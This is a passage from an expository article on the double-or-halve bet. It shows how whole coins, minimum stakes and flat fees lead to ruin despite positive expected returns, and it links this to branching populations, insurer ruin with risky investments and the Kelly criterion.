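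The expected number of rounds to ruin also changes abruptly, becoming infinite at p = 1/2. Below 1/2, it is 7/(1 − 2p) for a player starting with 100 coins, which gives 35 rounds at p = 0.4 and 350 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.4, betting the last coin is also a losing bet that returns 0.8 of a coin on average, yet mean wealth over all players still grows at close to 10% a round.

The formula for p above 1/2 looks like the one for a gambler who stakes a single coin each time, which Katriel's *Gambler's ruin probability* (2012) describes as standard in probability textbooks. The exponent in that formula is the gambler's starting number of coins, rather than how many digits that number has. A gambler who wins 51% of bets and starts with 100 coins therefore has a 1.8% chance of ever going broke, compared with 75.6% under the digit-based formula.

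### Other rounding rules and minimum stakes

Rounding up prevents ruin, since half of one coin then becomes one coin. Seven tails in a row take the player from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and further tails change nothing. The binary proof still works if it uses the player's wealth minus one, because tails deletes the last binary digit of that number and heads appends a 1. For the same tosses starting from 100 coins, rounding down bankrupts the player in the same round that rounding up first leaves them with one coin, which they can keep betting.

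If players round up, losing a bet with one coin left leaves them with one coin instead of half a coin, which raises the expected return on that coin to 50%. After 10,000 rounds, the median player who rounds up has about 10^20 coins. The median is still 100 coins if wealth is divisible, and zero if players round down.

A player could also settle each odd half-coin by a separate fair toss, rounding up on heads and down on tails. The expected return is then exactly 25% at every level of wealth, including one coin, but ruin is still certain. A player who always rounds up returns to one coin again and again. A second player, facing the same main tosses under any less generous rule, never has more than the first. At each return, the second player has either nothing or one coin and a fresh chance of losing it. The possibility of losing the last coin is therefore enough to make ruin certain, even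 without the small loss in expected value from rounding down.

A minimum stake forces players out sooner. Katriel's gambler, who could lose up to ν coins in one game, must stop when holding fewer than ν, which makes every amount from 0 to ν − 1 an absorbing state. The same applies to the double-or-halve bet at a table with a 10-coin minimum. A player who starts with 100 coins has to leave after four net halvings, with 6 coins. With a fair coin, 69.1% of players are out by round 100, compared with 48.4% when only zero ends the game. If the coin wins 60% of the time, the chance of ever having to leave is 19.8% instead of 5.9%. Making money divisible would not help players with a fair coin, because a fair walk reaches every level, including the one just below the minimum.

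Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, study multiplicative bets that stop at a threshold above zero, with the player keeping a smaller residual sum. When wealth moves continuously, their formula for the chance of ever hitting the threshold is

e^(−2md/s²),

where m is the typical growth rate, s is the size of the fluctuations and d is the logarithm of starting wealth divided by the threshold. When m is zero, as in the fair double-or-halve bet, the chance is 1 at any distance. When m is positive, a higher threshold means a smaller d and so a larger chance of ruin. Their main concern is how much of one's wealth to stake near such a threshold.

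### Populations of whole individuals

Ecologists found the same pattern in populations whose growth rate varies at random from one generation to the next. In *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*, Lewontin and Cohen (1969) concluded that such a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. The expected size depends on the arithmetic mean of the growth rates, but the fate of a typical population depends on their geometric mean, which for two equally likely rates is the square root of their product. A population that is equally likely to double or halve each generation has an arithmetic mean of 1.25 and a geometric mean of 1.

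As with divisible coins, such a population never reaches zero, so extinction has to mean falling below some small size. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, argue that the probability of extinction is well defined only when a population consists of whole individuals. In the double-or-halve case, extinction is certain with whole individuals, whereas with divisible numbers the chance of being below a given small size approaches one half over time.

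The standard model of this kind is the branching process in a random environment. *Branching processes in random environment which extinct at a given moment* (Böinghoff, Dyakonova and colleagues, 2010) credits it to Smith and Wilkinson. Each generation has a randomly chosen environment, which sets the probabilities that an individual has no offspring, one, two and so on. Individuals then reproduce independently according to those probabilities. In a version that matches the bet, each individual leaves two offspring in a good year, and either one or none, with equal probability, in a bad year. The expected population grows by 25% a generation.

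Afanasyev, Geiger and colleagues (2005), in *Criticality for Branching Processes in Random Environment*, track such a population through its associated random walk, which adds up the logarithm of each generation's average number of offspring. In the matching version, the walk goes up by ln 2 in a good year and down by ln 2 in a bad one. They call the process critical when the walk swings to ever higher and ever lower values, as this one does.

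Their proof that critical populations die out takes two steps. For a fixed sequence of good and bad years, the chance of being alive in any generation cannot exceed the expected population in that generation, and it never rises afterwards. So the chance of being alive now is at most the lowest expected population so far. If a population that started with 100 individuals has at some point had ten more bad years than good, its expected size at that point was 100/1,024, so the chance that anyone is alive afterwards is below 10%. The walk eventually falls below every level, so the chance of survival goes to zero.

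The branching model adds chance in each individual's number of offspring, which ecologists call demographic stochasticity. In a bad year, 100 individuals leave 50 offspring on average, give or take about five, whereas 100 coins always halve to exactly 50. For a million individuals the spread is about 500 either side of 500,000, which is too small to matter. In a very small population, the variation affects whether anyone survives. Three individuals have a 1 in 8 chance of leaving no offspring in a bad year, although three coins would always survive one halving. A last individual has an even chance of being replaced in a bad year, while a player's last coin is always lost on tails.

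These differences change how many populations survive, but not the pattern of decline. Afanasyev and colleagues proved that the chance of surviving n generations approaches a constant multiple of the chance that the associated walk has never gone below its starting point, and only the constant depends on the details of reproduction. For the double-or-halve environment, survival again falls as 1/√n. The few surviving populations are very large. *On the maximal displacement of critical branching random walk in random environment* (2025) gives their size as roughly e^(c√n), where c is a constant. In a constant environment with an average of one offspring per individual, surviving populations grow only in proportion to n.

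How a population dies out depends on how extreme the bad generations can be. A player in the whole-coin bet always goes broke from exactly one coin. Similarly, Böinghoff and colleagues found that when the logarithm of the average number of offspring has a finite variance, even populations that die out very late are small in the generation before. Vatutin and Wachtel (2008), in *Sudden Extinction of a Critical Branching Process in Random Environment*, found that when the variance is infinite, a population that has lasted a long time is typically very large just before a single generation wipes it out.

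Okabe and colleagues simulated populations that started with 100 individuals, using two rules for how many offspring each individual leaves. In one set of runs they fixed the arithmetic mean growth rate at 1.005 and the good-year rate at 1.29, so more frequent good years meant harsher bad years. Once more than half the years were good, almost every population died out, although a few exceptional runs kept the mean size growing exponentially. The two offspring rules gave different survival rates for the same average growth, because extinction depends heavily on how often an individual leaves no offspring.

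The geometric mean did not determine how long populations lasted, either. Okabe and colleagues compared three environments with the same geometric mean of 0.775, low enough that every population would eventually die out. After about 15 generations, the most variable environment, with growth rates of 0.5 and 1.2, had the most survivors, because large swings gave some populations a run of good years that delayed extinction. Spreading individuals across places with different weather also improved survival, much as independent coins help a pool.

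## Fees: how a small charge produces ruin on its own

Whole coins ruin players because there is a last coin to lose. A flat fee ruins them even if wealth can be divided without limit. With a fee of c coins a round,

new wealth = M × old wealth − c,

where M is 2 on heads and 1/2 on tails. Wealth stops at zero.

With a fair coin, a fee of even a millionth of a coin per toss ruins every player who keeps playing. For someone with 100 coins, a fee of one coin only reduces the expected gain on the next toss from 25 coins to 24, but it still leads to ruin if they keep playing.

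### Where the bet turns unfavourable

A player with W coins has 1.25W on average after the toss and then pays c, so the expected gain in a round is

W/4 − c.

With a fee of c coins, the bet is favourable when the player has more than 4c coins and unfavourable when the player has fewer. If the fee is one coin, a player with eight coins gains an average of one coin, and a player with three loses an average of a quarter of a coin. Below two coins the formula overstates the loss, because tails leaves too little to pay the whole fee.

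When the fee is one coin, a player with one coin gains nothing from heads, because the coin doubles to two and paying the fee leaves one. More generally, if the fee is c coins, a player with c coins or fewer can never have more than c again, and the next tails ends the game.

Players who quit as soon as the bet turns unfavourable save very little. With a fair coin toss and a fee of one coin, every player eventually drops below four coins, and those who quit then leave with between one and four.

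### The starting money needed to pay the fees

After two rounds, a player who began with W₀ coins has

M₂(M₁W₀ − c) − c = M₁M₂ × (W₀ − c/M₁ − c/(M₁M₂)).

The same step works for any number of rounds. Let Πₙ be the product of the first n multipliers, which is 2^S when doublings lead halvings by S. Then

Wₙ = Πₙ × (W₀ − c/Π₁ − c/Π₂ − … − c/Πₙ).

Since Πₙ is never negative or zero, ruin comes when the sum of the terms c/Π₁, c/Π₂ and so on reaches W₀.

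Each term is the amount of starting money that would have become exactly one fee by that round. After one halving, a one-coin fee uses up two of the original coins, because two coins have become one. After six net halvings, it uses up 64. The table follows a player with 100 coins and a one-coin fee through eight tosses.

| Toss | Wealth after the fee | Starting money this fee uses up | Total used up |
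|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 49 | 2 | 2 |
| Tails | 23.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Heads | 46 | 2 | 8 |
| Tails | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| Tails | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Tails | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| Tails | 1 | 32 | 68 |
| Tails | 0 | 64 | 132 |

The player pays seven one-coin fees in full, but these use up 68 of the original 100. The last fee would take another 64, and only 32 remain. The fastest way to be ruined is to get six tails in a row, which has a 1 in 64 chance.

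Fees also make the order of the tosses matter. Heads then tails leaves 98.5 coins, while tails then heads leaves 97, because the fee takes a larger share of a smaller balance.

If the player never stops, the sum has infinitely many terms, and its total is the starting money needed to pay every future fee. Probabilists call this total a perpetuity. *Limit theorems for discounted convergent perpetuities II* (2022) explains the name with a private pension fund that promises a client a payment every year forever. The perpetuity is the present value of that promise when the yearly discount factors are random.

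### Why no starting fortune is enough with a fair coin

With a fair coin, the perpetuity is infinite with probability 1 because the random walk S returns to zero infinitely often. At each return, the player's next fee costs c coins of starting money, so these fees eventually add up to more than any starting fortune.

Lower levels of the walk bring ruin sooner. For halvings to lead by m, they must first have led by 1, 2, 3 and so on. The fees at the first visit to each of those levels use up at least

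c × (2 + 4 + … + 2^m) = c × (2^(m+1) − 2)

coins of starting money. With 100 coins and a one-coin fee, the player is ruined by the time halvings lead by six, since the fees have then used up at least 126. The whole-coin player of the previous section lasts until they lead by seven. The same bound, combined with the reflection principle, gives a minimum for the share of players already ruined.

| Fee per round, starting from 100 coins | Lead of halvings that guarantees ruin | Ruined by round 100 | Ruined by round 10,000 |
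|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 6 | at least 55.1% | at least 95.2% |
| 0.01 coin | 13 | at least 19.3% | at least 89.7% |
| 0.000001 coin | 26 | at least 0.9% | at least 79.5% |

Cutting the fee by a factor of a million only adds 20 to the lead that guarantees ruin.

A one-coin fee ruins everyone in the end even if it is charged at random, in one round out of a thousand on average. *Recurrence and transience of random difference equations in the critical case* (Alsmeyer and Iksanov, 2021) shows that the sum grows to infinity with probability 1 whenever the logarithm of the cumulative multiplier keeps swinging to ever higher and ever lower values, as it does here. The payments in the sum may be random and often zero, as long as they are not always zero.

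Their main subject is the reverse case, in which the player receives money each round. If the player receives a wage of one coin instead of paying a fee, nobody can go broke, but nobody stays rich forever either. The player's wealth keeps returning to the same modest range, and the average wait between returns is infinite.

The expected time to ruin is infinite with a fee, as it is with whole coins. Over a large number of rounds n, about 0.8/√n of players never have more halvings than doublings. Fees use up about seven coins of these players' starting money on average, so more than nine in ten of those who start with 100 coins can still pay. The share of survivors therefore again falls no faster than in proportion to 1/√n.

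Mean wealth hardly suffers. If players could run up debts and go on betting them, the recursion would give a mean of exactly

4 + 96 × 1.25^n coins

for a 100-coin start and a one-coin fee. Real players stop at zero, so their mean is at least that high. The fee ruins all of them and takes at most 4% off the mean.

### Coins that favour heads

If heads is more likely than tails, the cumulative multiplier Πₙ grows exponentially in the long run, so later fees use up less and less starting money. Goldie and Maller proved the exact criterion, which Alsmeyer, Iksanov and Rösler quote in *On distributional properties of perpetuities* (2008). For a constant fee, the total starting money used up by fees is finite if the discount factor 1/Πₙ shrinks to zero, and grows without limit otherwise. The total is therefore finite when p, the probability of heads, is above 1/2, and infinite otherwise.

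Above 1/2, a player is ruined if the total exceeds the starting wealth, and survives forever if the total is smaller. Alsmeyer and colleagues prove that no single value of the total has a positive probability, so an exact tie has probability zero. Only the ratio W₀/c matters, so a one-coin fee is as dangerous to someone with 100 coins as a 100-coin fee is to someone with 10,000. Survivors' wealth eventually grows at the same typical rate as it would without a fee, because they have lost a fixed amount of starting money and the rest keeps multiplying.

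For coins only slightly better than fair, the total cost of all future fees is finite but has an infinite mean. Each toss multiplies the cost of a fee by 1/2 with probability p or by 2 with probability 1 − p, so the average multiplier is p/2 + 2(1 − p), which is below 1 only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.6, every player could in principle pay all future fees out of some finite sum, but the average of those sums over all players is infinite. Players therefore can't use the expected cost of their fees to decide how much to hold in reserve.

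The chance of ruin falls only as a power of starting wealth. The exponent κ solves

p × 2^(−κ) + (1 − p) × 2^κ = 1,

and the positive solution is κ = log₂(p/(1 − p)). The chance of ruin is then roughly proportional to (W₀/c)^(−κ). At p = 0.6 the exponent is 0.585, so doubling the starting wealth removes about a third of the risk.

| Chance of heads | Exponent κ | Chance of ruin from 100 coins with a one-coin fee | Chance of ruin after multiplying a large starting wealth by 1,000 |
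|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.058 | at least 78.7% | about 67% of what it was |
| 0.55 | 0.290 | at least 30.0% | about 14% |
| 0.60 | 0.585 | at least 8.8% | about 1.8% |
| 2/3 | 1 | at least 1.6% | about 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | at least 0.02% | about one millionth |

The minimum values in the third column are the chances that halvings ever lead by six.

### The theorem behind the power law

Harry Kesten first proved, in a version for several dimensions, that perpetuities of this kind have power-law tails. According to Kevei (2015), in *A note on the Kesten-Grincevičius-Goldie theorem*, Aleksandras Grincevičius partly rediscovered the result, and Charles Goldie later simplified the one-dimensional proof and extended it to other random equations. The theorem concerns a random quantity X that has the same distribution as AX + B, where A and B are random and independent of X. The total of all fees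 fits this form, with A = 1/M and B = c/M, because it equals the cost of the first fee plus an independent copy of the total divided by M, the multiplier from the first toss.

The theorem requires an exponent κ for which the average of A^κ is 1, and conditions that limit how likely A and B are to be very large. For large x, the chance that X exceeds x is then approximately a constant times x^(−κ).

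The proof uses the same kind of reweighting that earlier produced the 80% coin. Weighting each toss by A^κ turns a coin that lands heads with chance p into one that lands tails with chance p. So when a large fortune disappears with a 60% heads coin, it usually does so during a long stretch in which about 60% of tosses are tails. For a player who starts with a million coins and pays a one-coin fee, that stretch typically lasts about 100 rounds.

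Kevei also notes that the size of the perpetuity depends closely on the highest point of the associated random walk. For this coin, the highest point is the largest lead halvings ever take, which is when the fees are most expensive. Ruin from whole coins depends on the same lead, so the two sources of ruin share an exponent.

The usual form of the theorem, however, excludes the double-or-halve coin, because it assumes that the possible values of log A do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid, and here they are always plus or minus log 2. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (Kevei, 2016) treats evenly spaced steps, building on an earlier theorem of Grincevičius. The constant in front of x^(−κ) becomes a function that repeats each time x is multiplied by the step, which is 2 here. At p = 0.6, each doubling of a large starting fortune still cuts the chance of ruin by a third, but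 between doublings the chance need not follow a smooth power curve.

The repeating pattern is easy to see when fortunes are counted in whole coins. At p = 0.6, the chance of ruin is 5.9% for every starting fortune from 64 to 127 coins, then drops to 3.9% at 128. Kevei's example is the St Petersburg game, which pays 2^k coins if the first head comes on toss k. The chance of winning more than x coins keeps swinging between 1/x and 2/x as x grows. For fees, Kevei's theorem allows a similar swing but gives no practical way to calculate its size in general. The exponents in the table are exact, but any single constant multiplying the power is an approximation.

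### A percentage fee behaves differently

A fee of 1% of wealth after each toss changes the multipliers from 2 and 1/2 to 1.98 and 0.495. Mean wealth then grows by 23.75% a round. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9801, so a typical player loses 1% a round. After 100 rounds the median player has about 37% of the starting wealth, while the mean has grown by a factor of nearly 1.8 billion.

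This decline ends in literal ruin only if there is a smallest coin or a minimum stake. Unlike a percentage fee, a fixed fee takes a larger share of the player's fortune as that fortune shrinks. A one-coin fee takes 1% of a 100-coin fortune and 25% of a four-coin fortune.

A slightly better coin can fully offset a percentage fee. With a 1% fee, the typical growth rate returns to about zero if heads comes up 50.7% of the time, and with any higher chance of heads, everyone who keeps playing gets rich. With the same 50.7% chance of heads, a player who starts with 100 coins and pays a flat fee of one coin has at least an 84% chance of ruin. Some risk of ruin remains with the flat fee as long as the coin can land tails.

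Percentage fees lower the return available to meet fixed charges. Maher makes this point about insurance companies in *A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments*, where paying a dividend acts like a cut in the mean return on the company's investments and so raises the chance of ruin. In the coin game, adding a 1% charge to a flat fee lowers the typical growth rate by about 0.01 a round, so survival is no longer possible with a coin that barely allowed it before.

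### Pension payments from a volatile fund

The same recursion applies to insurers and pension funds that hold reserves in shares and owe fixed payments. The standard model replaces the coin with geometric Brownian motion that has mean return a and volatility σ. Its typical growth rate is a − σ²/2, which is positive only when 2a/σ² is above 1.

Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov (2015), in *In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous*, study a company that pays out annuities at a steady rate and receives a lump sum when a customer dies. One of their examples is the French *viager*, in which a homeowner hands over a house or flat in return for payments for life. If 2a/σ² is at most 1, the company is ruined with probability 1, however large its reserves. If it is above 1, the chance of ruin falls in proportion to u^(−β), where u is the initial reserve and

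β = 2a/σ² − 1.

The proof of the exact power law assumes that lump sums follow an exponential distribution, which is unrealistic for house prices. Proving that ruin is certain requires only a mild limit on how often very large lump sums arrive. Ruin remains certain even if the payment rate varies at random between two positive bounds.

If a fund must make regular payments and holds only an asset with a mean return of 7% a year, it is certain to fail when the asset's volatility is above about 37%, even though the expected return is positive. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov point out that the fund can avoid certain ruin by investing less than a fraction 2a/σ² of its reserves in the asset, where a is the mean return and σ is the volatility, and keeping the rest in cash. At 40% volatility, that fraction is 87.5%.

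Without incoming lump sums, the model is a smooth version of the flat-fee game and has an exact solution. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov use a theorem of Daniel Dufresne that gives the distribution of the starting money needed to cover all future payments. The table uses this distribution for a fund with a 7% mean return and 20% volatility, for which β = 2.5.

| Initial reserve, in years of payments | Chance of ever running out | Value from the power law |
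|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | 170% |
| 50 | 15% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 400 | 0.15% | 0.17% |

In the first row, the fund pays out 4% of its initial reserve each year, less than the asset's typical growth rate of 5%. It still has a 45% chance of eventually running out, because early losses force it to sell more of its assets to make the same payment. The power law is accurate for very large reserves, but for a reserve equal to 25 years of payments it gives an impossible probability.

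### Insurers with premiums and claims

Insurers reach the same boundary. In the classical Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer earns no interest on its reserves. If premiums exceed expected claims and very large claims are rare enough, its chance of ruin falls exponentially as reserves grow. If the insurer invests its reserves in a volatile asset, that chance falls only as a power of the reserves.

Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny (2010), in *Ruin probability in the presence of risky investments*, prove this for premium income that varies at random up to some maximum. When 2a/σ² is above 1, the chance of ruin lies between two constant multiples of u^(−β), whether or not premiums exceed expected claims. When it is 1 or less, and claims have no maximum size, ruin is certain. The case where it equals 1 is the closest comparison to the fair coin, because the typical growth rate is exactly zero. A profitable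 insurance business does not prevent ruin in that case, just as a 25% expected return does not prevent it for the player.

Later work has extended the power law to other patterns of payment. *On the Application of Laplace Transform to the Ruin Problem* (Antipov, 2025) derives it for random payments in both directions when 2a/σ² lies between 1 and 2. *On Integral Equations in the Ruin Theory with Risky Investments* (Antipov and Kabanov, 2026) proves it for business flows made up of infinitely many small jumps, covering both annuities and ordinary insurance. The exponent in these results is β, which depends only on the investment, provided that very large claims are rare enough.

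In *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments*, Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva (2026) found a formula for the chance of ruin at any level of reserves when claims follow an exponential distribution. They checked it against 200,000 simulated histories for each of 15 cases, and the largest gap between formula and simulation was about two standard errors. The formula can therefore be used to test how soon the power law becomes useful.

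The main example is an insurer that expects ten claims a year and collects premiums worth eleven average claims. Its safe account pays 2%, and its risky asset has a mean return of 9% and a volatility of 25%. With 30% of reserves in the risky asset, the limiting power law has an exponent of 13.58. At reserves of 20 average claims, a realistic size for this company, the chance of ruin falls with an exponent of only 3.03. The exponent of 13.58 appears only at reserves of several hundred average claims.

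Promyslov and colleagues measure reserves in years of premium income. For a portfolio with 10% volatility, the power law starts to apply at a reserve of 5.8 years if premiums exceed expected claims by 3%, and at 18 years if they exceed them by 10%. At 5% volatility, the figures are 23 and 73 years. The researchers put the capital of actual insurers at one or two years of premiums.

The error also affects decisions. At reserves equal to 35 average claims, the exact formula puts the safest share of risky assets at 24%, while minimising the power-law approximation gives 54%. An insurer that followed the approximation would raise its chance of ruin from 0.54% to 0.87%. Promyslov and colleagues varied the insurer's margin, the claim frequency, and the return and volatility of the risky asset, and in every case the approximation gave too large a risky share, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.0. Holding some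 risky assets is still safer than holding none, because the returns help the insurer escape the low reserves at which ordinary claims could ruin it.

They also made the claims smaller and more frequent while keeping the total expected cost the same. With claims a twentieth of the size and reserves unchanged, the chance of ruin fell from 0.56% to about 1 in 10^19 for the insurer with 30% in the risky asset, and from 3.4% to about 7 in 10 million for one with everything in it. Many small independent claims average out, as independent coin flips do across a pool of players. Writing more policies does not spread the investment risk, because the whole company shares the same investment.

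## The size of the stake: when a favourable bet grows wealth and when it ruins

A player can make the double-or-halve bet less dangerous by staking only a share f of their wealth on each toss, much as insurers and pension funds can offset a volatile asset by keeping part of their reserves in cash. With 100 coins and f = 1/2, the player stakes 50 and keeps 50. Heads doubles the stake to 100, for a total of 150, and tails halves it to 25, for a total of 75. After one head and one tail, in either order, the player has 112.5 coins, while a player who stakes everything on each toss has 100.

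### The stake with the fastest growth

Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f/2. With a fair coin, the typical growth rate is

½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − f/2) = ½ ln(1 + f(1 − f)/2).

The product f(1 − f) is zero for a player who stakes nothing, peaks at f = 1/2 and returns to zero for a player who stakes everything. The Kelly fraction for this bet is therefore one half, where typical growth is ½ ln 1.125, or about 6.1% a round. The expected return, f/4, keeps rising up to the full stake.

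| Share staked | Expected return a round | Typical growth a round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Players behind after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25% | 4.6% | 88 times the start | 0.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 361 times the start | 4.4% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 4.6% | 88 times the start | 18.4% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% | equal to the start | 46.0% |

Stakes of 25% and 75% have the same median, but the larger stake leaves about thirty times as many players behind.

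Typical growth is exactly zero when players stake all their wealth, so a rounding rule or a tiny fee is enough to ruin everyone who plays that way. Holding back 1% of wealth raises typical growth to 0.25% a round. If wealth can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts, everyone who keeps playing at this stake eventually gets rich, and even with a flat fee, some players who start with enough money avoid ruin. A player who borrowed to stake 120% of their wealth would have an expected return of 30% a round, but their wealth would typically shrink by 6.2% a round.

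Thorp gives a formula for the Kelly fraction, the best share of wealth to stake, when each coin staked wins b with probability p and otherwise loses a. The fraction is m/(ab), where m is the expected profit per coin staked. In the double-or-halve bet, b is 1 and a is 1/2, so the Kelly fraction is 3p − 1. At p = 0.4, a player who stakes everything typically loses about 13% a round, but one who stakes the Kelly fraction, 20%, typically gains about 1%. At p = 2/3, the Kelly fraction reaches 100%.

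The formula also shows how misjudging the coin reduces growth. A player who thinks a fair coin lands heads two times in three will stake everything and get no typical growth. If the player instead puts the chance of heads at 60%, the stake is 80% of their wealth, and typical growth is still 3.9% a round.

### Kelly's gambler and double-or-nothing

The rule is named after John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before they become public. The teams are equally matched, and the gambler can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything each time, which doubles the money with every bet. If the wire is right with probability p, staking everything still maximises expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 2p with each bet.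 But Kelly pointed out that a gambler who kept doing this indefinitely would go broke with probability one.

Kelly's gambler plays double-or-nothing, so a loss takes the whole stake. A gambler who stakes everything on every bet survives n bets only by winning them all, which has probability pⁿ, where p is the chance of winning each bet. With a wire that is right 90% of the time, the expected return is 80% a bet, but the chance of surviving 50 bets is about 0.5%. At 99% accuracy, the chance of surviving is 37% for 100 bets and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 bets.

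Better odds therefore only delay ruin in double-or-nothing, unless the gambler cannot lose at all. In the double-or-halve bet, by contrast, a better-than-even coin lets some whole-coin players survive forever. Ruin also comes sooner in double-or-nothing. An all-in gambler with a 99% chance of winning each bet lasts 100 bets on average, while the expected time to ruin in the fair double-or-halve bet is infinite.

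Thorp describes two unattractive extremes for a gambler with an edge. Maximising expected wealth means staking everything, which makes ruin almost certain. Minimising the chance of ruin means placing the smallest bet allowed every time, which also minimises the expected gain. Kelly's answer lies between them. If the gambler stakes a share f, the typical growth rate is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

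and the best share is 2p − 1. A gambler whose wire is right 90% of the time should stake 80%, for typical growth of 44.5% a bet. At 60% accuracy the figures are 20% and about 2%. Kelly's own interest was in communication. Measured in base-2 logarithms, the gambler's highest growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's theory.

Kelly wrote that he maximised the expected logarithm of wealth because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. This reason, he said, had nothing to do with how much the gambler valued money. It no longer holds if the gambler's wife allows one dollar a week for betting and forbids reinvesting the winnings. In that case, Kelly wrote, the gambler should maximise expected value on each bet. Kelly also accepted that in a game with a fixed last round, the right stake depends on how the gambler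 weighs being broke against having a fortune. Critics have questioned whether his rule still assumes that the value of money is logarithmic (see the later discussion of expected value).

### What Breiman added

Kelly compared only gamblers who divide their money the same way at every bet. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, let the stakes depend on everything that had happened so far and assumed that money is infinitely divisible. He proved that the ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly player's wealth converges to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival's total shortfall in expected logarithmic growth increases without bound, the ratio goes to zero.

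The double-or-halve bet shows how these two results fit together. Two players start with equal wealth and bet on the same fair coin tosses, one staking everything each round and the other staking half. Heads multiplies the ratio of the first player's wealth to the second's by 2/1.5 = 4/3, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The average ratio is exactly 1 after any number of rounds. But a head and a tail together multiply the ratio by 8/9, so it falls by about 5.7% in a typical round. After 100 rounds the all-in player is ahead only 4.4% of the time. The gains in those few cases are large enough to keep the average ratio at 1 and to give the all-in player the larger expected wealth, 4.9 billion times the starting amount against about 130,000 times.

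Breiman also showed that the Kelly strategy minimises the expected time to reach a very large target. In the double-or-halve bet, multiplying wealth by a million takes about 235 rounds on average at the Kelly fraction and about 310 with a stake of 25%. If wealth is divisible, a player who stakes everything is also certain to reach the target eventually, but the expected number of rounds is infinite.

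Other strategies can do better than the Kelly strategy when there is a fixed deadline. Breiman described one that maximises the chance of reaching a given sum within n plays by adjusting the stake to the money in hand and the plays left. He still recommended the Kelly strategy as a good approximation.

### How far a Kelly player can fall

The stake that grows wealth fastest still allows heavy losses, but their probability has a simple upper limit. This stake, the Kelly fraction, multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.75 on tails. The reciprocal of wealth is therefore multiplied by 2/3 or 4/3. These average to 1, so the reciprocal's expected value never changes, just as a gambler's expected money stays constant in a fair game.

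Suppose the player starts with one unit of wealth, and let q be the chance of ever falling to a share x of it. When that happens, the reciprocal of wealth is at least 1/x. These cases contribute at least q/x to the average reciprocal, which is 1, so q cannot exceed x. The chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth is therefore at most 50%, and the chance of falling to a tenth is at most 10%. A single loss takes only a quarter of the player's wealth, so wealth that drops past a level lands no lower than three quarters of it. By the same reasoning, q is at least 0.75x, so the upper limit is fairly close to the true chance.

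Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) prove a more general version in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*. Let M be the random factor that multiplies wealth in one round. If the average of M^(−λ) is at most 1 for some positive λ, the chance of ever falling below a share x of starting wealth is less than x^λ. When the Kelly fraction is strictly between 0 and 1, betting it makes the average of 1/M exactly 1, so the condition holds with λ = 1.

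For a player who stakes 25% of their wealth on each double-or-halve bet, λ is 2.94, and the chance of ever falling to a tenth of the starting wealth is about 1 in 1,000. At a stake of 75%, λ is 0.34 and that chance is between 39% and 46%. At the full stake, λ is zero and the theorem puts no limit on that chance.

A minimum stake weakens a Kelly player's protection against ruin but does not remove it. If money is divisible but the smallest allowed stake is one coin, a Kelly player who stakes half their money needs at least two coins to bet, so ruin means falling below two. The chance of ruin is between 1.5% and 2% for a player who starts with 100 coins, and at most two in a million for one who starts with a million. Under the same rule, a player who stakes everything on a fair coin each time is certain to be forced out, whatever their starting fortune.

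Rounding to whole coins makes the player's position slightly worse. A player with two coins who stakes one will have three after heads. After tails the staked coin rounds down to nothing, leaving one. The average reciprocal rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the fair-game argument no longer holds exactly. A larger quantity, 6/(W + 6), can replace the reciprocal for a player with W coins who stakes half of them, rounded down but never less than one coin. From four coins upwards, this quantity is at least as large as its average after the next toss, and it is an upper limit on the chance of ever going broke. The limit is 5.7% for a player starting with 100 coins and six in a million for one starting with a million. These figures support Thorp's view that a small minimum bet hardly matters to a Kelly player.

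Flat fees act in a similar way. The exponent κ from the previous section equals 1 at the Kelly fraction, so doubling a large starting fortune halves the chance that fees ever ruin the player.

### Staking less than the Kelly fraction

Many gamblers find a 50% chance of losing half their money too high, so they stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, a practice called fractional Kelly. In the double-or-halve bet, half Kelly means staking 25% of current wealth. Compared with full Kelly, this keeps about three quarters of the typical growth and reduces the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth from at most 50% to at most 13%.

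Busseti and colleagues instead let the gambler set a limit on risk, then find the stake that gives the fastest growth within it. A gambler might want less than a 10% chance of ever falling below 70% of the starting wealth, which corresponds to λ = 6.46. For the double-or-halve bet, the method then gives a stake of 13% and typical growth of 2.8% a round, a little under half the maximum. When a bet has only two outcomes, the method always gives either the full Kelly stake or a fraction of it.

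Fractional Kelly and the method of Busseti and colleagues can give different results when the gambler spreads money over many bets. In a test with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, Busseti and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100 rounds each. Full Kelly grew wealth at a rate of 0.062 a round, but it fell below 70% of starting wealth in about 40% of the simulations. With that risk set at about 10%, their method had a growth rate of 0.047, compared with around 0.035 for fractional Kelly. Their method did better because it changed the mix of bets as well as their total size. In a second test, with returns more like those of financial assets, the two methods performed about equally well.

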